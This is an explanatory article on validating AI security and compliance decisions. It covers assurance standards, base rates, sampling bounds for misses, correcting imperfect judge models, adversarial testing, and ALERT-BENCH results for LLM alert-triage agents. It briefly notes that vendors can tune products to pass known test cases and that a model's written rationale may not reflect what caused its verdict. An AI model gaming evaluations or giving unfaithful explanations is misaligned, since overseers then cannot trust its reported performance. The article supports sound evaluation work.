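# AI assurance: how security and compliance decisions made by AI systems are validated

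## What does it mean to assure a security or compliance decision made by AI?

AI assurance means giving people who must rely on an AI system justified confidence that it meets stated criteria. The term comes from accountancy, where an independent accountant examines a company's figures so that shareholders and lenders do not have to take management's word for them. Organisations now apply assurance to software that decides whether a security alert deserves attention, whether a suspicious payment may go through, or whether a company follows a rule. Much of the newer software runs on large language models, which are trained on text and can search an organisation's records and return a verdict with a written explanation. Errors in these verdicts can be hard to notice because the verdict often ends the case.

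### Three kinds of decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Detection rules scan activity logs and raise an alert when they find a suspicious pattern. Alert triage is the decision to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system that starts from one alert, searches for related activity on other machines and at other times, and then closes the case without further review (dismissal) or sends it to a person (escalation).

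Most alerts are harmless. Many are what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate in that setting. In a sample of 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues drew from a recorded attack scenario, 433 came from a rule that fires when somebody logs in successfully to a mail server, and none of them belonged to the attack. If the system dismisses a real attack, the intruder carries on unseen, and the organisation and the people whose data it holds bear the loss. A needless escalation takes up an analyst's time and lengthens a queue that is usually too long.

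Banks face a similar sorting task with payments. Monitoring software flags a transfer that fits a pattern of money laundering, in which criminals disguise their proceeds as legitimate income. A human or machine reviewer then checks the amount, the parties, the account's history and what the bank knows about its customer, and either clears the payment or escalates it for possible reporting to the authorities. If the bank clears a laundered payment, victims of the underlying crime may lose a chance of redress and the bank risks a penalty. If it reports an innocent payment, the customer may lose the use of the account, sometimes without learning why.

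Auditors have to decide whether evidence shows that a control works. A control is a measure that an organisation says it applies, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The auditor receives the wording of the requirement and evidence such as a written policy, a screenshot of the settings and an export of login records. The auditor then finds that the control works, that it does not, or that the evidence is insufficient to tell. Wrongly passing a control harms outsiders, such as customers and insurers, who read the finding but never see the evidence, while wrongly failing one leads the company to fix a control that already works.

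### The accountants' model of assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013, since amended), a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires five elements in an assurance engagement: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a written report with a conclusion. The responsible party answers for the subject matter, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. The responsible party may be one of the intended users but cannot be the only one.

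For a triage system, the responsible party might be the head of the SOC, the practitioner might be an outside auditor, and the users might be the company's board, clients and insurer. According to *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the responsible party and the users can belong to the same organisation as long as they are different people, such as managers who run the operation and a board that oversees them.

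Criteria are the benchmarks the practitioner measures against. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. By its definition, criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. "The system handles alerts sensibly" is too vague to be a criterion, but "the system escalates at least 95 of every 100 attacks in an agreed set of test cases" could qualify.

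The IAASB offers some rules of thumb for judging evidence, but warns that there are many exceptions. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from outside the responsible party, when it is obtained by direct observation rather than inquiry, and when it was recorded at the time rather than recalled later. An auditor who tries to log in with only a password therefore learns more about multi-factor authentication than one who asks the administrator whether it is switched on. By the same reasoning, a vendor's own accuracy figure for its triage product is weak evidence until someone else reproduces it.

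The practitioner's conclusion can give either reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states an opinion, for example that a company has complied with a law in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner has done less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the company hadn't complied. Reasonable assurance is still not certainty, because practitioners test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

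An AI system's place in this scheme depends on who uses it. A triage system is part of the subject matter, because the SOC runs it and the auditor examines it. A system that reads control evidence for an auditor is part of the examination, and its mistakes go directly into a report that other people trust. The IAASB holds the practitioner solely responsible for the conclusion, even when the practitioner relies on an outside expert. Its 2013 text defines an expert as an individual or an organisation, so software counts as a tool, and the auditor who used it is responsible for its errors.

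In 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, began to study how far this model would apply to AI. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), an early UK government account of that work, uses a supermarket ready meal as a comparison. The shop and the shopper both rely on agreed food standards and on checks that others perform earlier in the supply chain. A company that buys a triage product is in the shop's position, particularly when the vendor has built the product on another firm's language model.

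The CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) then adopted all five elements for two purposes: to find out whether a system deserves trust, and to communicate that finding in a usable form to people who cannot check it themselves. The CDEI wanted trust to match the facts, because trusting a bad system exposes its users to harm and distrusting a good one wastes it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) shortened the definition to measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. It also tied the practice to agreed technical standards: "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

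The IAASB requires the three parties in any assurance engagement, but later definitions for AI are looser. The CDEI wrote that the evidence "often" comes through an independent third party, while conceding that a supplier's assurance of its own product will in many cases not justify trust. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, goes further. It defines assurance as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life, which a developer could in principle carry out alone. That is good engineering practice, but the definition leaves out people who rely on the outcome without having taken part in the process. The IAASB's definition includes them, so it is a better fit for decisions whose harms often fall on outsiders.

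### Testing, audit, verification and validation

Several related activities, including testing, supply evidence for assurance but do not amount to it. Testing means running a system on cases and recording what it does. A test result becomes assurance only when someone has set the criteria, judged whether the evidence is sufficient and reported a conclusion to the people who depend on it.

"Audit" is more ambiguous, and in 2021 the UK government found that people in AI used it for two different activities. In a compliance audit, an examiner reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies and the rules that apply to it. An examiner could complete a compliance audit of a bank's payment screening without submitting any test payments. In a bias audit, which comes from research on discrimination, the examiner feeds a system chosen inputs and compares the outputs. The inputs might be, for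 example, two equally qualified CVs under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. From here on, "audit" alone means an examiner's review of an organisation or system against stated requirements.

Verification is checking that a system or decision conforms to a specification or rule. Validation is checking that a system is fit for its purpose in its actual setting. Robbins and colleagues define the terms in much the same way, with verification testing whether the system satisfies its requirements and validation testing whether it satisfies the needs behind them. Suppose a company writes the rule "escalate every login from a country where we have no staff". An engineer can verify that the system escalates all such logins. But if the intruders who target this company rent servers in its home city, the system won't escalate their logins, even though it passes verification.

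The methods differ in how precisely a requirement must be stated. The CDEI placed them on a spectrum from impact assessment, a structured judgement about possible future harm, to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement. Proof is the strongest evidence available, but it is possible only when the requirement can be stated exactly. "Two forms of identification before access" may be exact enough, but a requirement that relies on the word "suspicious" is not.

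### Errors and base rates

Testing a decision system involves counting two kinds of mistake: false negatives, or misses, where the system dismisses a real attack or violation, and false positives, where it flags a harmless case. As lecture notes in the University of Texas' *Intrusion Detection* point out, it is easy to avoid one kind but hard to avoid both. A system could avoid every miss by escalating all cases, or every false positive by closing them all.

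To count either, the scorer needs a reference answer for each case, meaning the verdict treated as correct. Choosing that verdict can be difficult because some alerts are neither successful attacks nor benign. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured alerts in a working SOC, and the title of their paper, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, includes attempts as a third category. An attempted attack that fails is hostile but may do no damage, so the scorer has to decide beforehand whether a system that dismisses it has missed an attack or saved an analyst some work.

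The base rate, the share of all cases that are real attacks or violations, strongly affects what the counts mean. For example, a hypothetical company's detectors raise 100,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are attacks, so the base rate is 0.1%. Its triage system closes 90,000 alerts and escalates 10,000. A system that closed all 100,000 would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every attack.

The company's actual system scores lower than that however well it works. If all 100 attacks are among the 10,000 escalated alerts, it is right 90,100 times. If none of them are, it is right 89,900 times. Accuracy moves only from 89.9% to 90.1% between a system that catches nothing and one that catches everything, so the figure is close to worthless here. Suppose, for illustration, that the system catches 90 of the 100:

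| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless alerts | 9,910 | 89,990 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Using one month of results, a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.99% of the alerts its product closed were harmless. A critic could use the same results to show that the product missed one attack in ten, or that more than 99% of the alerts it sent to analysts were false alarms.

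The last of them follows from a result that Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought to computer security. He argued that the false alarm rate, more than the ability to detect intrusions, limits how well a detection system performs. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of attacks that the system escalates and *f* for the share of harmless cases that it escalates. The chance that an escalated alert is a real attack is then

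*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

In the table, *d* is 90% and *f* is about 9.9%, so only 0.9% of the alerts flagged as attacks are real, or one real attack for every 110 false alarms. Raising *d* to 100% increases that share only to 1.0%, while cutting *f* to a tenth of its value increases it to more than 8%. Harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are real attacks.

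Test sets can hide this. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, 225 of the 1,247 alerts belonged to the attack, a base rate of 18%. A system with the error rates in the table would look far better on that sample, because about two in three of its escalations would be genuine. Readers need to know the base rate behind such a figure before expecting the same result in practice.

### One decision, a stream of decisions, and the organisation

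Counts of this kind describe a stream of decisions, but assurance can have other targets. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, lists products, services, organisations and professionals. For decisions made by AI, it helps to distinguish claims about one decision (closing this alert was right), about a stream of decisions (the system misses fewer than a stated share of attacks), and about the organisation that runs the system (it trains its staff, approves changes and keeps records).

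The organisation, its AI system and each decision the system makes need separate evidence. An examiner of the organisation reads policies and interviews managers. This is worth doing because a badly run organisation will probably not notice when its system starts to fail. But a company can carefully document, review and approve a poor model. A certificate that it manages AI responsibly does not show that its triage system catches attacks, and it shows even less about whether the system was right to close a particular alert.

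A good overall record also doesn't show that a particular decision was right. In the invented month, a closed alert picked at random has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being an attack. But the alert that someone later asks about is seldom random. They ask because it came from a server that has since leaked data, and the average is a poor guide to that server. The examiner has to gather the evidence again and see whether it leads to the same verdict, a procedure that accountants call re-performance. One sound decision is also poor evidence about 90,000 others. Under the IAASB framework, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period that the practitioner examined and does not extend to the next.

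### Why a decision may be opaque

Re-performance can show that a verdict was right, but not why the system reached it. A system that was right for a bad reason may be wrong on the next case that looks similar. A decision is opaque when the people who must answer for it cannot tell what actually caused it. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of expertise, and the complexity of the model.

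A vendor that keeps its detection rules, its instructions to the model or its test results secret can solve this problem for an auditor by sharing them in confidence. It need not publish them, and sometimes it should not, since a money launderer who knew the threshold for a flag would stay below it. However, confidential sharing still leaves the public and the customer under suspicion unable to see the material.

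Lack of expertise is a different obstacle. Access to code does not help a compliance officer who cannot read it. She needs training or a specialist to read it for her, and if she uses a specialist, she has to rely on that person instead of the vendor.

Disclosure does much less to overcome the model's own complexity. A large language model computes its output from billions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a reason such as "the login came from an unfamiliar country". Some developers publish their weights, but even a reader who has all of them cannot tell from them what caused a particular verdict. Tsegai and colleagues say they use language models in triage because an analyst can inspect the written rationale that accompanies a verdict and overrule it. But the rationale is another output of the same model, and it may or may not match what produced the verdict. Access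 does at least let an examiner run the model again on the same alert with one fact changed and see whether the verdict changes.

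## How can anyone tell how often the decisions are right?

To measure an error rate, an organisation needs many decisions and a reference answer for each. A triage system makes thousands of decisions, but reference answers are hard to get. The organisation can ask experts to label cases, wait for later events to show the answer, plant cases whose answer it already knows, or take the answer from the text of a rule.

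### Where reference answers come from

In expert labelling, an experienced analyst investigates a case afresh and records a verdict, but experts disagree. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a software agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of conversations, a first round of review raised 147 suspected faults, but a verifier tasked with refuting each one confirmed only 85. If two analysts disagree on 5% of alerts, their labels can't establish that a system is wrong on only 1%.

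Labellers are also more likely to agree with the machine's verdict when they can see it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, acknowledges that its own labelling form had this flaw because it displayed the verdict. A careful SOC therefore hides the system's verdict and rationale, gives each case to two analysts and asks a third to settle disagreements. It should also record this process. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that a health dataset's documentation state who chose the labels and how, and identify any that depended on individual discretion.

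Later events can show whether a decision was right without an expert's opinion. For example, a stolen customer list may turn up for sale, or police may charge the holder of an account that the bank had cleared. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "outcomes analysis" for comparing a model's outputs with what happened. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the comparison works for any system that gives verdicts. However, an intrusion may be discovered only months after the system closed the alert, when the vendor has already replaced the model, and some laundering is never discovered. A year with no known misses is therefore weak evidence that the system missed nothing.

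Testers can avoid the wait by planting cases. They run a harmless imitation attack on the company's own network, or put a made-up suspicious payment in the queue, and see what the system does. The reference answer is certain because the testers know what they planted. But they can plant only cases they have thought of, and real intruders may behave differently.

Planted cases also become less useful once a vendor has seen them, because the vendor can tune its product to pass. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

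For compliance decisions, the rule may determine the correct decision. If a policy requires a second proof of identity on every administrator account, anyone with the list of accounts can count the ones that lack it. This is harder when the policy is ambiguous, for example if it doesn't specify whether "administrator account" includes an account that only a backup program uses.

One remedy is to turn the rule into yes-or-no questions before anyone scores a case. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) did this for 49 sample exchanges with AI models, using checklists based on the EU's AI Act and material from French data protection and cybersecurity authorities. A checklist makes labels more consistent because every labeller applies the same reading of the rule, but a regulator or court may still prefer a different reading.

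### Misses that nobody investigates

Most organisations collect reference answers as a by-product of ordinary work, which distorts their count of the system's errors. Analysts investigate the alerts that the system escalates, so they learn which were false alarms, but hardly anyone investigates the alerts it closes. A security operations centre can therefore know its false positives in detail while knowing almost nothing about the threats the system missed.

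*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail decisions to describe the general problem. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. The recorded outcomes therefore cover only the defendants judges chose to release, and do not represent all defendants. Medical researchers had encountered the same problem decades earlier and called it verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients.

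Selective labels also make it harder to compare a new system with the one it would replace. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a lender that wanted to automate small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the lender could use the repayment record to check which decision was right. It couldn't check the loans that the officer had refused and the software would have approved, because they had no repayment record.

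A SOC that replays last year's alerts through a new triage system has the same problem. It has investigation records for alerts that the old system escalated and the new one closes, but none for alerts that the old system closed and the new one escalates. If there are 500 alerts in this uninvestigated group, the new system would have caught between 0 and 500 additional attacks, and the existing records cannot narrow that range. D'Amour explains that for an AI system that has run only on old data, the width of such a range depends on the share of cases in this group.

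Analysts in the SOC, however, can reopen the 500 alerts as long as the logs survive, whereas nobody can find out whether an applicant the lender refused would have repaid. Reopening the alerts would settle the comparison between the two systems, but it would not reveal attacks whose alerts both systems closed.

Statisticians sometimes correct for selective records by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. This assumes that every case had some chance of receiving a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption is rarely reasonable, because people never label the cases they find easy to dismiss. An organisation can make the assumption true by choosing some closed cases at random and investigating them as fully as if the system had escalated them.

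Banks have a related practice called below-the-line testing. Their transaction monitoring raises an alert when activity crosses a threshold, such as an amount or a number of transfers. Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, describes below-the-line testing as sampling activity just under the threshold to see whether any of it should have raised an alert. Above-the-line testing checks whether the existing alerts are worth reviewing.

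*Tuning suspicious transaction monitoring scenarios combining AML expertise and data*, by the consultancy Protiviti, outlines a procedure in which staff change the alert threshold in a test copy of the monitoring system, generate new alerts and have reviewers examine them. For example, a bank that flags transfers above €5,000 to a new payee might lower the threshold to €4,000 in the test copy. If reviewers would have reported several of the extra transfers to the authorities, the live threshold is too high.

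US examiners also test transactions above and below the alert threshold. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let the number of available staff drive the test results. Institutions are tempted to do this because a lower threshold means more alerts and more work.

Below-the-line testing finds missed laundering just below a threshold, but not laundering that stays far below it or follows a pattern for which the bank has no threshold. An AI system that weighs many facts together may have no visible threshold. The nearest equivalent test is to sample the cases the system closed with the least confidence, plus a random sample of the rest in case its confidence is misplaced.

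### How many checks a low miss rate requires

Random checks of closed cases give an unbiased estimate, but they take a great deal of work when attacks are rare. In the invented month from the previous section, the system closed 90,000 alerts, including 10 attacks that the company does not know about. Its reviewers choose 300 closed alerts at random, investigate each one and find no missed attacks.

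If a share *p* of the closed alerts are attacks, the chance that 300 random checks find none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the rate were higher, the checks would have found at least one attack more than 95% of the time, so the reviewers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%. The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same figure. After *n* checks that find no attacks, it puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n*.

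A bound of 1% of 90,000 allows up to 900 misses. Since the month contained only 100 attacks, the bound doesn't rule out that the system missed all of them. A system that wrongly closed all 100 would still pass this check about 72% of the time.

| Clean checks | Upper bound on the share of closed alerts that are attacks | Possible misses among 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
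| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9 |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 299 clean trials for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The company would need about 30,000 clean checks for a bound of 0.01%. At ten minutes each, those checks would take 5,000 hours, and a single miss would raise the bound.

*SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts in large collections of records, points out that the rule slightly overstates the risk when reviewers draw a large part of a fixed set without repeats. If reviewers had examined 30,000 of the 90,000 alerts, or a third of them, an exact calculation would lower the limit only from nine misses to seven.

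A test that finds no failures can provide little evidence about the failure rate when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of a security vendor, compares two hypotheses about a system's failure rate, one twice as high as the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure divide the odds in favour of the higher rate by almost 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces those odds by less than a quarter. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare ones, which require other evidence.

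Measuring misses takes less work with planted attacks, because every test case is an attack. Suppose testers plant 60 and the system escalates them all. By the rule of three, the miss rate for that kind of attack is at most about 5%. If the month's 100 real attacks resembled the planted ones, the company should expect no more than about five misses. The invented system, which misses one attack in ten, would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of catching all 60. So 60 planted attacks can reveal a weakness that reviewers would almost certainly miss if they checked 300 closed alerts.

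This calculation treats the 60 attacks as independent trials. If the testers ran one script 60 times with small changes, they learned little more than from a single run. When a small test set covers several requirements, the score for each one rests on even fewer cases. Dussert's 49 exchanges cover five regulatory criteria, or about ten per criterion. A system that handled ten cases correctly could still be wrong 26% of the time.

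### Checking where misses are likely

Reviewers can reduce the work through stratified sampling, which means dividing the closed alerts into groups and checking some groups more heavily than others. To show that a group of *N* closed alerts contains no more than *M* misses, reviewers must check about 3*N*/*M* of them and find no misses. For the same *M*, a group one-fifteenth the size needs one-fifteenth as many checks.

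Suppose 6,000 of the 90,000 closed alerts involve servers that hold customer data, and eight of the ten misses are among them. If reviewers check 2,000 alerts from this group, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one miss. If they spread 2,000 checks evenly over all 90,000, the chance is only 20%, and they would need about 25,000 checks to reach 96%.

To estimate the total number of misses, the reviewers weight each case they check by the number of cases it represents. They checked one in three of the alerts in the group, so a miss found there counts as three. If they also check 1,000 of the other 84,000, a miss found among those counts as 84. Leaving out the weights would make the system look far worse than it is, because the reviewers checked a larger share of the alerts where misses were likely.

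Stratification still leaves uncertainty about the lightly checked group, where a thousand clean checks allow for about 250 misses among the 84,000. Whether the company can accept that depends on how much harm an attack on those machines could do. The grouping should draw on facts that the triage system did not supply, such as the type of server. If the system's own risk scores define the groups, an attack that it scored far too low will end up in the group that reviewers check least.

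### Correcting for an imperfect checker

This section has so far assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. But an organisation that wants to check thousands of decisions may use junior staff or a judge model (a language model that scores another system's output), and either can be wrong. The organisation can still estimate how often the decisions are right if it knows the checker's error rates and corrects for them.

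Suppose an AI system has judged 20,000 controls and a checker flags 5% of its decisions as wrong. The checker's sensitivity, meaning the share of wrong decisions that it flags, is 0.80. Its specificity, the share of right decisions that it passes, is 0.97. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for such cases in 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

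The estimated error rate here is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. This is much lower than 5% because more than half of the checker's flags are mistakes. Out of 20,000 decisions, about 520 are wrong, and the checker flags 416 of them. It also flags 3% of the 19,480 right decisions, which adds 584 flags, for a total of 1,000.

The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the specificity were 0.96, the corrected rate would be 1.3%, and if it were 0.98, the corrected rate would be 3.8%. Human reviewers would have to label roughly 1,000 correct decisions to estimate the specificity to within about one percentage point.

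Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. They also show how to divide a limited number of labels by starting with a small pilot, then adding labels where they will narrow the interval most. In the example, their variance formula gives a split of about 16 labels on right decisions for every one on a wrong decision, because most of the uncertainty comes from false flags.

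When few decisions are wrong, the formula can fail. In the example, a flagged share below 3% would give a negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* includes a dataset with only three labels of the type needed to estimate specificity, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction also cannot work when a checker flags nothing at all. Zhang and colleagues found this in their ordering agent, whose automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 faults.

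The low base rate in alert triage causes the same problem. Applied to the 90,000 closed alerts, this checker would flag about 2,700 harmless ones and eight of the ten attacks. No realistic estimate of its specificity is precise enough to reveal the eight attacks by subtracting the expected false flags from the total. The flags can still direct human work, since reviewers who investigated all 2,708 flagged alerts would find the eight attacks.

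Reusing a checker's error rates from one AI system on another is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of cases changes, provided the checker's errors depend only on whether a decision is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail. He measured a checker's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a checker no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same checker scored 0.09 when judging one model's answers and 0.38 when judging another's.

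In one of Fiedler's comparisons, an estimate that used the same checker error rates for both models indicated with high confidence that the worse model was better. A company that replaces its triage model should therefore measure its checker's error rates again on the new model's decisions before trusting a corrected rate.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine labels with a small set of human labels and obtain valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the machine works. That makes the method attractive when the checker is itself opaque. For an error rate, the estimate is

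machine rate on all cases + (human rate − machine rate) on the cases that humans also labelled.

The checker flags 5.0% of the same 20,000 decisions as wrong. Human experts label a random 500 of the 20,000 and find 14 wrong, or 2.8%. The checker flags 26 of those 500, or 5.2%, so it overstates the error rate by 2.4 percentage points. The corrected estimate for all 20,000 is 5.0% − 2.4%, again 2.6%.

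Machine labels can make the estimate less precise. Suppose that in the 500 cases the checker flags 15 right decisions and passes three wrong ones. With that many disagreements, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of about 1.4 points, so the organisation would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the checker.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight calculated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to about 1.2 points. Getting that margin from human labels alone would take about 720 of them instead of 500, a modest gain that a better checker would increase.

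Both methods assume that the human labels are correct. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, the corrected rate will be wrong too, and the narrower interval will make it look more certain.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the human-labelled cases to be a random sample of the cases the estimate describes. An organisation cannot use only the escalated cases its analysts investigated, because that would bring back the problem of selective labels.

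### From the tested cases to other cases

Even a correctly measured accuracy rate applies only to some set of cases, and reports are often vague about which ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

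Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test contains only some of the questions it could have. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without a significant difference in generalized accuracy. If a vendor's product beats a rival on 200 test alerts, the vendor may have shown only that its product is better on those 200.

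Language models add another source of variation because they can answer the same question differently on different runs. NIST's researchers applied statistical models that separate this inconsistency from differences between questions to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A set of the language models averaged about 83% on two of the tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the argument task, but their scores varied more between questions.

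Running a triage system several times on the same alert will reveal whether its answers vary. If it is consistently wrong about certain alerts, repeated runs will only reproduce the error, so testers need a wider range of cases. NIST's approach gives more precise estimates than a simple average, but it requires more assumptions about the data, and a report should state them.

A test may also contain no example of some kinds of failure. A classical method estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases examined. If reviewers examine 1,000 cases and four kinds of failure appear just once, that chance is about 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this probability that stays valid no matter when testers stop, which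 suits teams that review cases week by week. The bound assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones.

### Opponents who choose the cases

Intruders and money launderers can break that assumption deliberately. A miss rate measured on past attacks is an average over different kinds of attack, weighted by how often each occurred. An opponent who discovers which kind the system misses can switch to using that kind exclusively.

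Suppose a system catches every past attack except those of one kind, which made up 1% of the total. Its miss rate on past attacks is correctly measured as 1%. If an attacker then uses only that kind, the miss rate against that attacker is 100%. A larger sample of past attacks would have made the 1% figure more precise, but nobody could have predicted the 100% from it.

A more cautious measure is the highest miss rate for any kind of attack on an agreed list. With 20 kinds on the list and 60 planted attacks of each, testers would run 1,200 tests. If the system catches them all, testers can be 95% confident, for each kind separately, that the miss rate is below about 5%. They would be less confident that all 20 miss rates are below that level.

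*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the statements. The bound that covers all 20 kinds then rises to about 9.5%. To bring the bound back to 5%, testers need 117 attacks of each kind, or 2,340 in total, and the result still applies only to the kinds on the list.

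Skilled testers who adapt to what they see behave more like a real opponent. Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on the testing procedure and the assumed threat as well as on the model, so a figure from one procedure does not apply to another. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign would succeed against nine in ten weak systems but only one in ten strong ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. If the campaign succeeded almost as often against strong systems, a failed campaign would be very little evidence that a system is strong. These success rates are invented, and a company that hires testers seldom knows the real ones.

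Any claim about how often a system misses something should therefore specify the assumed opponent, including what they know about the system and how often they can try. Randomly reviewing closed cases also gives some protection, because an opponent cannot be sure that a given kind of case will escape human review. But if people review 300 of 90,000 closed alerts, each alert has only a 1 in 300 chance of being checked.

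## How often are current systems right, and where do they fail?

Researchers often test triage systems on staged attacks, for which they know the reference answers. ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai et al., October 2026) is one such test for alert triage.

### ALERT-BENCH

The test used four days of logs from a company network under attack, with the attack events labeled. Tsegai and colleagues replayed the logs in time order through Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, which raised the alerts. They passed each alert to an agent, a program in which a language model chooses what to search for, reads the results and decides what to do next.

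The agent started with only the alert. It could look up related alerts, search the logs for an address or user name, count alerts by type and look for unusual spikes. It had to escalate or dismiss the alert and justify its verdict in writing, with the correct label hidden until scoring.

The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. The agents all used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same search tools, and differed only in how they organised their work.

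| Approach | How the agent works | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs a few searches, then decides | 3 | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 7 | 115 (51%) |
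| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions and revises | 10 | 158 (70%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert but missed the most, partly because its review stage overturned many correct verdicts.

Tsegai and colleagues summarise each approach with an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of attacks that the system escalates, and precision is the share of escalated alerts that are attacks. Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts and one harmless alert, so its recall was 0.596 and its precision was 0.993. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

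2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

Direct-Prompt's F1 is 268 / (268 + 91 + 1), or 0.744, where 1 is perfect. The same verdicts are 93% accurate, but F1 does not count correctly closed alerts, so a system cannot raise its F1 by closing easy cases.

F1 also has weaknesses. It treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few security teams would accept, and it changes with the base rate. The invented company's triage system catches nine in ten attacks, but its F1 is only 0.02 because it also escalates 9,910 harmless alerts.

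### Empty searches and thin dismissals

Tsegai and colleagues used transcripts of all 6,235 investigations to look for the point at which attacks were missed, which was often a search that returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty search result means only that one query matched nothing. Suppose an intruder's tool requests a long list of guessed page addresses from a web server, each once. An agent that searches for the page address in its alert will find only that alert, while a search for the sender would find all the requests. AIDA, a multi-agent system that the same researchers built after this study, missed an attack this way in a second recorded scenario.

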